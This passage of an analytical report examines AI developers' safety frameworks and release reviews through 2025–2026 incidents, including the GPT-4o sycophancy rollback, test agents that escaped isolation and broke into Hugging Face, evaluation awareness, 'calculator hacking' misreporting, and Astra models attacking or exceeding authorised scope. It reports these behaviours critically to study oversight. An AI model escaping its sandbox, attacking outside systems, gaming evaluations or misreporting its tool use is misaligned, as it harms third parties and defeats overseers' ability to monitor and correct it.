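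Most importantly, Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. For example, they point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A score based on the text gives a company credit for a promise whether or not the company keeps it.

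### Duties to review the policy

Testing a new model and reviewing the procedure are different tasks. A test may show that the latest model is more capable than the last one, but somebody has to ask separately whether the tests still cover the danger.

OpenAI promised to do this at least once a year. Anthropic promised to re-approve the safeguards of its next safety level at least annually once they were in place, and to add any thresholds that would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's first framework had also recommended yearly safety drills, hoping to build "muscle memory" for emergencies. The 2025 version gave drills a lower priority in favour of continuous attempts to break the safeguards. Such attempts are good for finding a weak filter, but they don't give executives practice at stopping a release.

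Governments then made some of these duties binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues add that the framework must cover internal deployment, and that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

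Fining companies for breaking their own promises also makes vague promises safer for them, because a developer that has written only "we may notify the police" can hardly break its word. Stelling and colleagues found several companies moving towards such wording in 2025. xAI, for instance, had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but changed this to "may notify".

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must supply their framework to the European AI Office and assess it every twelve months. They must assess it sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it is no longer adequate or that they are no longer following it. A good revision trigger combines a date with an event in this way, because the scheduled assessment happens even if nobody has noticed a problem.

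### An eightfold rise between reviews

Twelve months is a common interval for reviewing company policies, and in most industries it would be a reasonable one. In 2026, Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, and the UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, both reported that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling roughly every four months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need for the task. If the doubling time is $d$ months and the interval between reviews is $T$ months, task length grows between reviews by a factor of

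$$2^{T/d} = 2^{12/4} = 8$$

A model that could manage one-hour tasks at one review would have successors managing a full working day by the next. The intervals in the policies compare as follows:

| Interval | Example | Rise in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | OpenAI's reports under the 2023 framework | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | Naver's schedule for retesting models | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | Anthropic's limit for a new full assessment | 2.8 times |
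| 12 months | OpenAI's review of its framework, SB 53, the EU code | 8 times |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The Institute's estimate of 4.2 months gives a 7.2-fold rise in a year, while seven months would give only a 3.3-fold rise. Even at the slower pace, the tests examined in a yearly review would have been designed for much less capable models. Anthropic used the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours as an early checkpoint for automated research. At four months per doubling, models would go from two-hour to eight-hour tasks in eight months.

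A company that completed its yearly review on time could therefore still be inert in Hannan and Freeman's sense. But it is free to review sooner, and it would still be testing individual models between reviews.

However, an eightfold rise in task length does not mean an eightfold rise in risk. Going from one minute to eight may make no difference to an attacker, while going from two hours to sixteen may let a model complete a whole break-in. The measure also comes largely from software tasks, so it may be a poor guide to whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen, where one piece of good advice could matter more than hours of unaided work. Nor does task length account for who can use the model, what it can connect to, or how good the safeguards and defenders are, all of which affect harm.

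Reliability also complicates the comparison, because the usual measure records the tasks that a model completes half the time. This understates the danger from an attacker who can make ten independent attempts at such a task, since he would have a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. The measure overstates the danger if a single failed attempt would alert the defenders.

The length of the tasks a model can complete is more useful as a warning that a developer's tests may be out of date. A developer could promise to review its tests whenever a model completes tasks twice as long as those the tests were designed around. At the pace reported in 2026, it would have to do this about three times a year. It could limit the effort by changing only the tests that had stopped working.

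## AI incidents and release decisions as tests of the procedures

Published policies record what developers promised to do. Outsiders learn how staff reviewed particular models mainly from incidents and from the few releases that a company limited, delayed or cancelled. Many familiar dangers simply grew over this period, but the more useful cases are those where the risk changed in kind, arose at a different stage or became harder to detect.

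### A flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had gone through:

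| Check | What staff looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user | Did not stop the launch |
| A trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
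| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model's behaviour felt right | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had yet made that work part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

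The tests that could block a launch concentrated on people who want to do harm. The danger with the new GPT-4o was that it gave well-meaning users the flattery they seemed to like. OpenAI added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. The same model could therefore do more damage through flattery in 2025 than in 2024.

Another weakness of the user trial was that it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had introduced as a reward in training. OpenAI thinks this change and others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model that had learned to flatter people for approval would tend to do well in the trial because of its flattery, so the trial gave little independent evidence that the training had worked.

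OpenAI then had to choose between favourable measurements and the unease of a few testers. The standing procedure produced this conflict but had no rule for which kind of evidence should count for more. The company released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The marketing and sales departments that fought over a price cut also had different kinds of evidence and had not agreed beforehand how to weigh them.

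OpenAI withdrew the model because of how it behaved in use. Staff monitored it for two days, concluded on the Sunday that its behaviour was unacceptable, changed its system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on the Monday. This worked tolerably well because OpenAI could take the model back, but doing so could not have undone a theft or a cyberattack.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. OpenAI's account is fairly credible on the main point, that it overruled its own experts, since a company gains little by admitting this. But it leaves out how many testers objected, how strongly, and who made the decision.

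### Harm during testing

A review before release cannot prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of AI agents, which are models that use tools and act on their own. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The agents also got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and an account at an unnamed service.

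OpenAI had several warnings:

1. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet.
2. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents communicating through an improvised message board. The evaluation continued.
3. On 8 July, the main part of the attack began. It reached its height between 11 and 13 July.
4. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in the following week, without knowing which model was responsible.
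5. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it.

The first two steps come from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and the dates of the attack come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI therefore had about six weeks after the first escape, and eleven days after the alert, before the main attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

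The alert of 27 June stands out in hindsight. Judging the staff who let the tests continue would require knowing how many other alerts they received that month and how many of those were false alarms. The escape in May is harder to excuse, because an isolated environment that lets models reach the internet has failed at its purpose. A rule to stop the tests after any escape until someone found the cause would not have required anyone to foresee an attack on another company.

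OpenAI also had better monitoring than it was using. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the guardrails it applies to the models its customers use would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI was not running that monitoring during the tests because it had underestimated the model.

If that is right, the reasoning was circular. A developer runs such a test to find out how capable a model is. If it uses its existing estimate of the model's ability to decide how closely to watch the test, the test will have the least protection when the estimate is most wrong. The 2025 policies made a similar assumption by tying safeguards to abilities that staff had already found. A developer could avoid the problem by guarding each test as if the model had the ability being tested. This would make testing slower and more expensive, and the precautions would usually prove unnecessary.

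Underestimating the model's ability can't be the whole explanation, though. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. METR, which examined the agents' behaviour separately, thought they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Closer monitoring might have stopped them in time, but it would not have removed the tendency. OpenAI concluded that it needed to keep its alignment work, monitoring and security ahead of its models' capabilities, and to pace those capabilities where necessary.

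Other developers had similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's systems hacked three organisations, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test of its cyber abilities, and Meta's Muse hacked another company after an error in the set-up of a test. Four companies with different policies and managers had this problem within one year, so carelessness at one of them seems unlikely to explain it. They may all have assumed that a test is safe because the model has not yet been released, which was much closer to the truth when models could only answer questions.

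The release procedure played almost no part in stopping the attack on Hugging Face because no release decision was pending. Hugging Face told the public about the break-in before OpenAI did.

### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness can distort a release review without causing any visible incident, because staff see only a good result.

In June 2026, a month before the attack, OpenAI published a method meant to reduce this problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes it roughly as follows:

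1. Staff take recent conversations between users and a model already in use, and remove the details that identify people.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Automated graders count known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and an automated audit looks for new kinds.
5. The share of bad replies becomes a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.
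6. If OpenAI releases the model, staff measure the real rate in the same way and compare it with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. To find out whether the simulation gave itself away, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether each conversation came from real use or from an evaluation:

| Source of the conversation | Share that GPT-5.2 classed as an evaluation |
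|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% |
| Traditional tests | Almost 100% |

The last figure comes from traditional tests that consisted mainly of artificial examples, including well-known coding problems, so it does not mean that models recognise nearly every test in a release review. OpenAI points out that many of its own tests draw on real conversations and don't have this weakness. Because a model might suspect a test without admitting it when asked, the researchers also searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about tests or oversight, and again found similar rates in real and simulated use. This check works only while models write down what they are thinking.

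*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, examines 13 cases in which the true rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's existing method, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right in 7, about as many as would be expected by chance.

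Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked for GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did not forecast the rates better overall than assuming that each would stay the same. The researchers had registered a prediction that it would. "No change" was a good guess because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the better forecast in 8. This kind of method is therefore most useful when the risk has changed, though 11 categories are too few to say how much better it is.

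Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast by dividing the larger of the two rates by the smaller:

$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2},\ \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 cases per 100,000, the forecast would have been below it, but the released model's rate would have been more than three times the limit. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they think engineers can reduce. They updated the method after GPT-5.4's release, though they fixed their forecasts before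 looking at the outcomes.

The method is also unsuited to rare disasters. Suppose that a failure occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in a million simulated ones is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-7}\right)^{10^{6}}\approx 9.5\%$$

A service handling a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day would then have about ten such failures daily. OpenAI says developers still need to test models by deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, but models may recognise these tests more easily than any others.

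The researchers also tried the method on agents, forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour by replaying 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4. Another model simulated the files and tools. A developer could do this before giving a model to its staff, so part of the review would happen earlier. The method probably wouldn't have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents in that attack were taking a hacking test, and ordinary office work contains few similar situations.

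Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests of AI research ability that they could no longer rule out the next threshold, according to the system card published with the model in February 2026. Anthropic therefore based part of its assessment on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 people who took part thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools.

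One advantage of a survey over a test is that staff see the model doing ordinary work, where there are fewer signs that it is being assessed. But Anthropic surveyed only 16 people, and even if it had picked them at random, the result would be compatible with about 17% of its researchers holding the opposite view. The respondents also worked for a company that would have had to meet stricter requirements if they had said yes. Staff can also be wrong about what a model can do, as OpenAI's apparently were a few months later.

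In its 2025 review, OpenAI gave good measurements more weight than testers' unease, while Anthropic, in its 2026 review, relied on staff confidence to make up for measurements that were no longer informative. Both companies accepted the evidence that favoured going ahead. Two cases don't establish a habit, but a developer could guard against one by deciding how much weight to give staff opinion before learning what it is.

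### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

In August and September 2026, OpenAI followed something close to the sequence in its written policy. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model. It began a limited release two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

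The standing procedure mattered here. OpenAI had defined the threshold more than a year earlier, staff compared the model with it, and the comparison led to restrictions that lost the company some customers' goodwill. Without the threshold, executives could have argued about whether the model's abilities were alarming enough to discuss.

But OpenAI's 2025 framework had not specified which safeguards a Critical model would need, so staff had to decide on the restrictions in August, when the model was nearly finished. OpenAI also acted as soon as it could not rule out the danger, which was more cautious than its 2025 procedure required when evidence was unclear.

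The attack on Hugging Face may explain some of that caution. OpenAI had admitted responsibility for it less than three weeks before raising the alarm about Astra, and another serious cyber incident would have been very damaging. Nobody can tell from the public record whether the same test results would have led to the same restrictions in a year without such an attack.

Later tests by the UK AI Security Institute support the decision to treat the model as dangerous. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version, with OpenAI's filters for cyber requests switched off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

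The tests also point to a weakness in restricting who may use a model's cyber abilities. Such limits are a sensible defence against malicious customers, but they don't address attacks that nobody requested. OpenAI has to depend on its filters, its monitoring and the model's own restraint to guard against those. Because the tests were run with the filters off, they couldn't show how often the public version would do the same thing.

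### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns from OpenAI's researchers and reports that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

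Judgement probably played a larger part here than it had in the rating of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's 2025 framework set thresholds for levels of ability in three categories, and a tendency to exceed instructions is not one of those abilities. Somebody had to decide how much of that tendency was acceptable, and the word "balancing" suggests that they weighed it against the model's usefulness rather than comparing it with a fixed limit.

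The outcome was the opposite of the GPT-4o decision, in which OpenAI had overruled its testers. Several things had changed since then. The company had said in 2025 that it would let behavioural problems block a launch. In 2026 the researchers had test results, which are harder to dismiss than a feeling that something is slightly off. The Hugging Face incident had also given everyone at the company an example of what a model could do outside its authorised scope.

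Outside pressure was also unusually strong. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that, in the same week, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. Releasing another model with a known tendency to overstep would have been hard to defend to regulators. The researchers' concerns alone may have been sufficient, but the company has published too little about its discussions for outsiders to know.

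### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced several delays at once, and some headlines conflated them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes a pause in the general release of new advanced models from a delay of at least six weeks in the early training of the next one. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that the training delay was a proactive step and not a response to a safety problem. That statement does not apply to the pause in releases. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic was holding back some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse met a higher standard. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company had postponed the full internal deployment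 of one model.

A release procedure is meant to hold back a model whose safeguards are too weak. But the reports do not mention a threshold the models had crossed or a test the safeguards had failed. A "higher standard" could mean that Anthropic raised its requirements after seeing the safeguards, in which case the decision depended more on its executives' judgement than on a rule they had set in advance. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, however, reports that the safeguards were not strong enough to prevent potential misuse. If so, the ordinary procedure might have required the same decision.

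In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards rules that he wants governments to impose on all leading developers. He thinks stopping AI development altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to make it safe. These aims give Anthropic a reason, largely unrelated to any particular model, to announce a pause publicly. It is therefore difficult to tell how far the company was following its procedure and how far it was setting an example.

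Anthropic faced outside pressure both to be cautious and to move quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally. UNN describes pressure from investors to release models quickly, and Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before it announced the pause. Its share price rose on the day of the announcement, by about 7% according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. But the post points out that index funds also had to buy the shares that day. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the pause.

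Tech Trenches found that Anthropic disclosed on 26 October, among the investor risks in its share prospectus, that it had delayed training by more than a month. Criticism in November therefore can't have caused the delay, though earlier criticism might have. A company also has legal reasons not to invent a delay in a prospectus. But outsiders never saw the original starting date, and Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough to begin training.

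The pause in releases is even harder to interpret. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. Either the pause began after those releases, or it covers only more advanced models. In either case, outsiders don't know which models Anthropic would have released without the pause, or when.

An earlier delay involved a larger visible sacrifice. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months for safety. According to Tech Trenches, he thought the company had probably given up a significant part of its lead over competitors. The same post reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day in April when Anthropic announced it and called it too dangerous for the public. Holding a model back protects people only if the developer can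 also prevent unauthorised access.

### Cases that never become public

Apart from the user trials and government tests, nearly all this evidence comes from the companies whose procedures it concerns, and they choose what to investigate and publish. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and includes none of the employees' reasoning. Accident investigators would consider the lack of employees' reasoning a serious omission. Diane Vaughan could explain NASA's decisions because she had records of what engineers thought before the accident. Without similar records, outsiders can see that OpenAI's tests continued after the alert in June, but not why the people in charge thought that was reasonable.

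Independent assessors can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI (2026) asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour in the incident. Anthropic let METR work inside the company from August to October 2026, but Tech Trenches reports that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the leading companies have not given evaluators the full employee-level access they had promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

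Evidence of near misses is even scarcer. Anthropic found the break-ins at three organisations by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and announced them nine days after OpenAI's admission. If each break-in took place in a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them. KTVU reports that Google disclosed its May incidents in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Those attacks on other companies succeeded, and an agent that tried and failed to break in would have left fewer traces and given its developer less reason to tell anyone. The law may not require disclosure either. According to The Next Web, European reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

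Successful reviews are also missing from the public record. If testers find a fault and engineers correct it before release, the public sees an ordinary launch. The published cases are therefore mainly failures too large to hide and cases of restraint that a company chose to publicise or a newspaper discovered. They can show that a particular check failed or that a company was able to stop a release, but not how often reviews catch dangerous models, because nobody outside the companies knows how many dangerous models were reviewed.

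The decisions to hold models back are hard to judge even individually. Nobody will learn what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it in October. The limits on GPT-6 Astra, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause on releases also came within five months of the Hugging Face incident, when the companies were under close scrutiny. Anthropic held Mythos back before the incident, from February to June according to Tech Trenches, but outsiders know the length and cost of that delay mainly from Amodei's later account. A better test of the standing procedures would be a decision to stop a profitable release after a long period without incidents.

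## How AI developers have rewritten their approval procedures

Anthropic and OpenAI changed their standing procedures in 2026. Anthropic replaced fixed conditions for stopping with regular published risk assessments. OpenAI added checks on models that nobody outside the company uses yet, and promised to rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

Frequent revision is not suspicious in itself. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared companies' safety commitments to the early version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He argued that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their rules and whether they settle the questions they left open. But the number of revisions does not show whether the rules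 became stronger or weaker. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2025) that she was concerned about companies giving a risk less priority just as their models came closer to posing it.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff had to show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. METR noted in an early comparison of such policies that they also set conditions for halting development if a company's safeguards were too weak.

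Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, partly because its tests could neither confirm nor rule out that a model had crossed some thresholds. The tests of Claude Opus 4.6's ability in AI research were an example. Under the old rule, Anthropic might have had to treat every later model as dangerous just because its tests had become too easy. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, had criticised the first version of the policy on related grounds. She found that its numerical thresholds lacked a rigorous justification, and wanted a way to hold developers accountable if they wrongly classed a dangerous model as safe.

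The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the main parts of the new version:

- Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering the dangers, the evidence, the safeguards and its own past decisions.
- A public roadmap sets out its future safety work. Anthropic may change the roadmap, but will try not to make it less ambitious.
- The chief executive, another senior executive, the board and Anthropic's separate trust can each block big advances in capability.
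- The safeguards that Anthropic already applied to its most capable models stay in place, and its security must now protect against insiders. The 2025 version had excluded sophisticated insiders from its next security standard.

The reports are supposed to state the absolute risk from a model as well as the marginal risk, meaning how much danger the model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The marginal figure alone can make a dangerous model look harmless. Suppose five companies sell models that are equally useful to a terrorist. Each company could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, since he could use another model if that company withdrew its own, even though withdrawing all five would remove the danger.

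### A promise that other people relied on

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists several complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that version 3.0 abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risk. thezvi agrees that Anthropic broke promises, and adds that many people had relied on them when making important decisions. He thinks the new policy is a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

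A published rule helps people coordinate outside the company as well as inside it. Engineers choosing an employer can use it to predict what the company will do, and so can competitors deciding whether they can risk waiting. Version 3.0 lets them predict when Anthropic's next risk report will appear, but not what would make the company stop.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of decisions the company had made to its own disadvantage, including supporting California's SB 53, aggressively filtering biological requests and delaying the Mythos model. Most of that delay came after the policy changed, which shows that Anthropic could hold a model back without the old rule. But its present executives made each of these choices, and a rule is most useful when the people in charge would rather not follow it.

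Version 3.0 also describes what Anthropic would like the law to require of every developer. thezvi objects that if safety requires those measures, a company that does less is not doing enough by its own account. Anthropic could reply that one company's restraint achieves little while others carry on. That is a serious argument for common rules, but until those rules exist, every company can use it to excuse doing less.

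### Telling an update from a weakening

Companies usually describe a revision as an improvement, so outsiders need a way of checking that doesn't depend on the description. One possible test is the following:

1. Before the revision, somebody writes down a fixed set of cases. It should include past models, near misses and invented models whose test results are unclear.
2. Reviewers apply the old procedure and the new one to each case. If the new one leaves the decision to executives' judgement, they count the model as released, because nobody can hold the company to a stop it hasn't promised.
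3. They pick out every model that the old procedure would have stopped and the new one would release.
4. For each of these, they ask whether the reason for releasing it would still apply if the model were far more dangerous.

A revision weakens an approval procedure if the developer's reason for it would apply however dangerous the models were. Suppose a developer drops a test because experiments showed that the answers it flags are useless to attackers. This is an update, because the reason would not apply if the answers were useful. Dropping the test because a competitor releases models faster weakens the procedure, because the competitor's speed has nothing to do with how dangerous the developer's models are.

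Reviewers have to compare the old and new procedures case by case because totals can be misleading. If the old procedure stops 8 of 20 models and the new one stops 9, the new one looks stricter, but it might stop four models that the old one approved and approve three that the old one stopped. Those three could be the most dangerous of the 20.

By this test, version 3.0 weakened one part of Anthropic's procedure and strengthened another. When a model's tests are inconclusive and its stronger safeguards aren't ready, the 2025 rule required Anthropic to wait, whereas version 3.0 lets it go ahead if its executives find the argument strong enough. Inconclusive tests made the old rule awkward, but they would be just as inconclusive for a far more dangerous model. Version 3.0 also adds a safeguard by requiring protection against insiders.

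A weaker procedure may still be the right choice. If stopping alone would only let a more reckless company take the lead, a developer could reduce the total risk by carrying on. The test can't determine whether that is the case, because it measures only how well a procedure protects against the developer's own models. But a company using the test must make this argument openly instead of calling the change an improvement in method.

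### OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to that breach and to the finding that the Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI described the changes as part of a wider tightening and not only a response to the breach. Both explanations are plausible. The 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards a Critical model would need, so OpenAI would have had to write new rules that summer even if its agents had never attacked anyone.

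OpenAI also acknowledged that the risk had moved to an earlier stage. It said that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable, and that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the increasing risk.

The most specific change was to monitoring. According to Constantin, classifiers now examine every token, or fragment of text, that a model produces, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions. Since 7 August, it has also applied the monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that the classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators,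 which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

Half an hour is short compared with the Hugging Face attack, which lasted for days. But OpenAI's staff had received an alert eleven days before the main attack and the tests still continued, so a faster alert is useful only if somebody has to act on it.

The monitoring increases the computation needed for training by about 20%, so a run that would have taken ten weeks would take about twelve on the same machines. Staff will notice the extra two weeks every time but seldom see what the monitoring prevented, so they may be tempted to drop it after a few years without an incident.

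OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement for its Preparedness Framework by the beginning of December. It rated Astra Critical under the existing framework on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*. Keeping the old thresholds while adding new controls was sensible, because if OpenAI had suspended its old rules in August, it would have had nothing to compare Astra with. But this also left the procedure spread over several documents.

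OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May and already in force, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach and said the new framework applies parts of it to those duties. The new framework covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025. It mainly concerns models that outsiders can use, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

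### Safety cases before training

In September, OpenAI chose safety cases as its tool for addressing what should happen before a training run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, and it describes the framework for putting them into practice as unfinished. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, summarises the guidelines. The main operational steps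 are these:

- Somebody writes a dissent in the form of a "pre-mortem", which imagines that the run has gone badly and explains why.
- The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run.
- Staff can pause the run if necessary and return to an earlier version of the model.
- The documents state which risks remain.

OpenAI describes the second step as approval by senior leadership, while thezvi treats it as a set of veto points and would also give vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff. If a run needs all three signatures, any of the three people can stop it, a power the Safety Advisory Group never had over releases.

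Three approvers protect a company only if each of them examines the evidence. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they check independently, the chance that at least one notices is

$$1-(1-0.5)^3 = 87.5\%$$

If three approvers each have a 50% chance of catching a flaw, but two of them sign because they trust the third, the chance of catching it is still 50%. The organisations behind the Nimrod safety case had this problem. Requiring a written dissent could help by giving someone the job of looking for flaws, though a dissenter who has to object to every run might end up submitting much the same objections each time.

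The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical measures. Developers should track whether a model recognises tests, and set levels of test recognition that would block the model. They should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. An urgent alert should reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected run. This last measure would directly address the failure to act on June's alert.

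The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. thezvi also says they lack a rule that an attempt to cause harm counts as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Without such a rule, staff might record a prevented escape as a success.

Whether people write frank dissents depends on what they expect to happen afterwards. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who then published an open letter asking the company to preserve its ability to monitor models and to protect open discussion. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's reply that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even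 if OpenAI is, colleagues who are unsure what the rules allow may write more cautiously. In the heart-surgery study, the teams that adapted best were those whose members felt safe to speak up.

### A review at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends the controls from training to release. It divides a model's life into three stages, and a model has to pass a safety review to move to the next:

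| Stage | Main protection |
|---|---|
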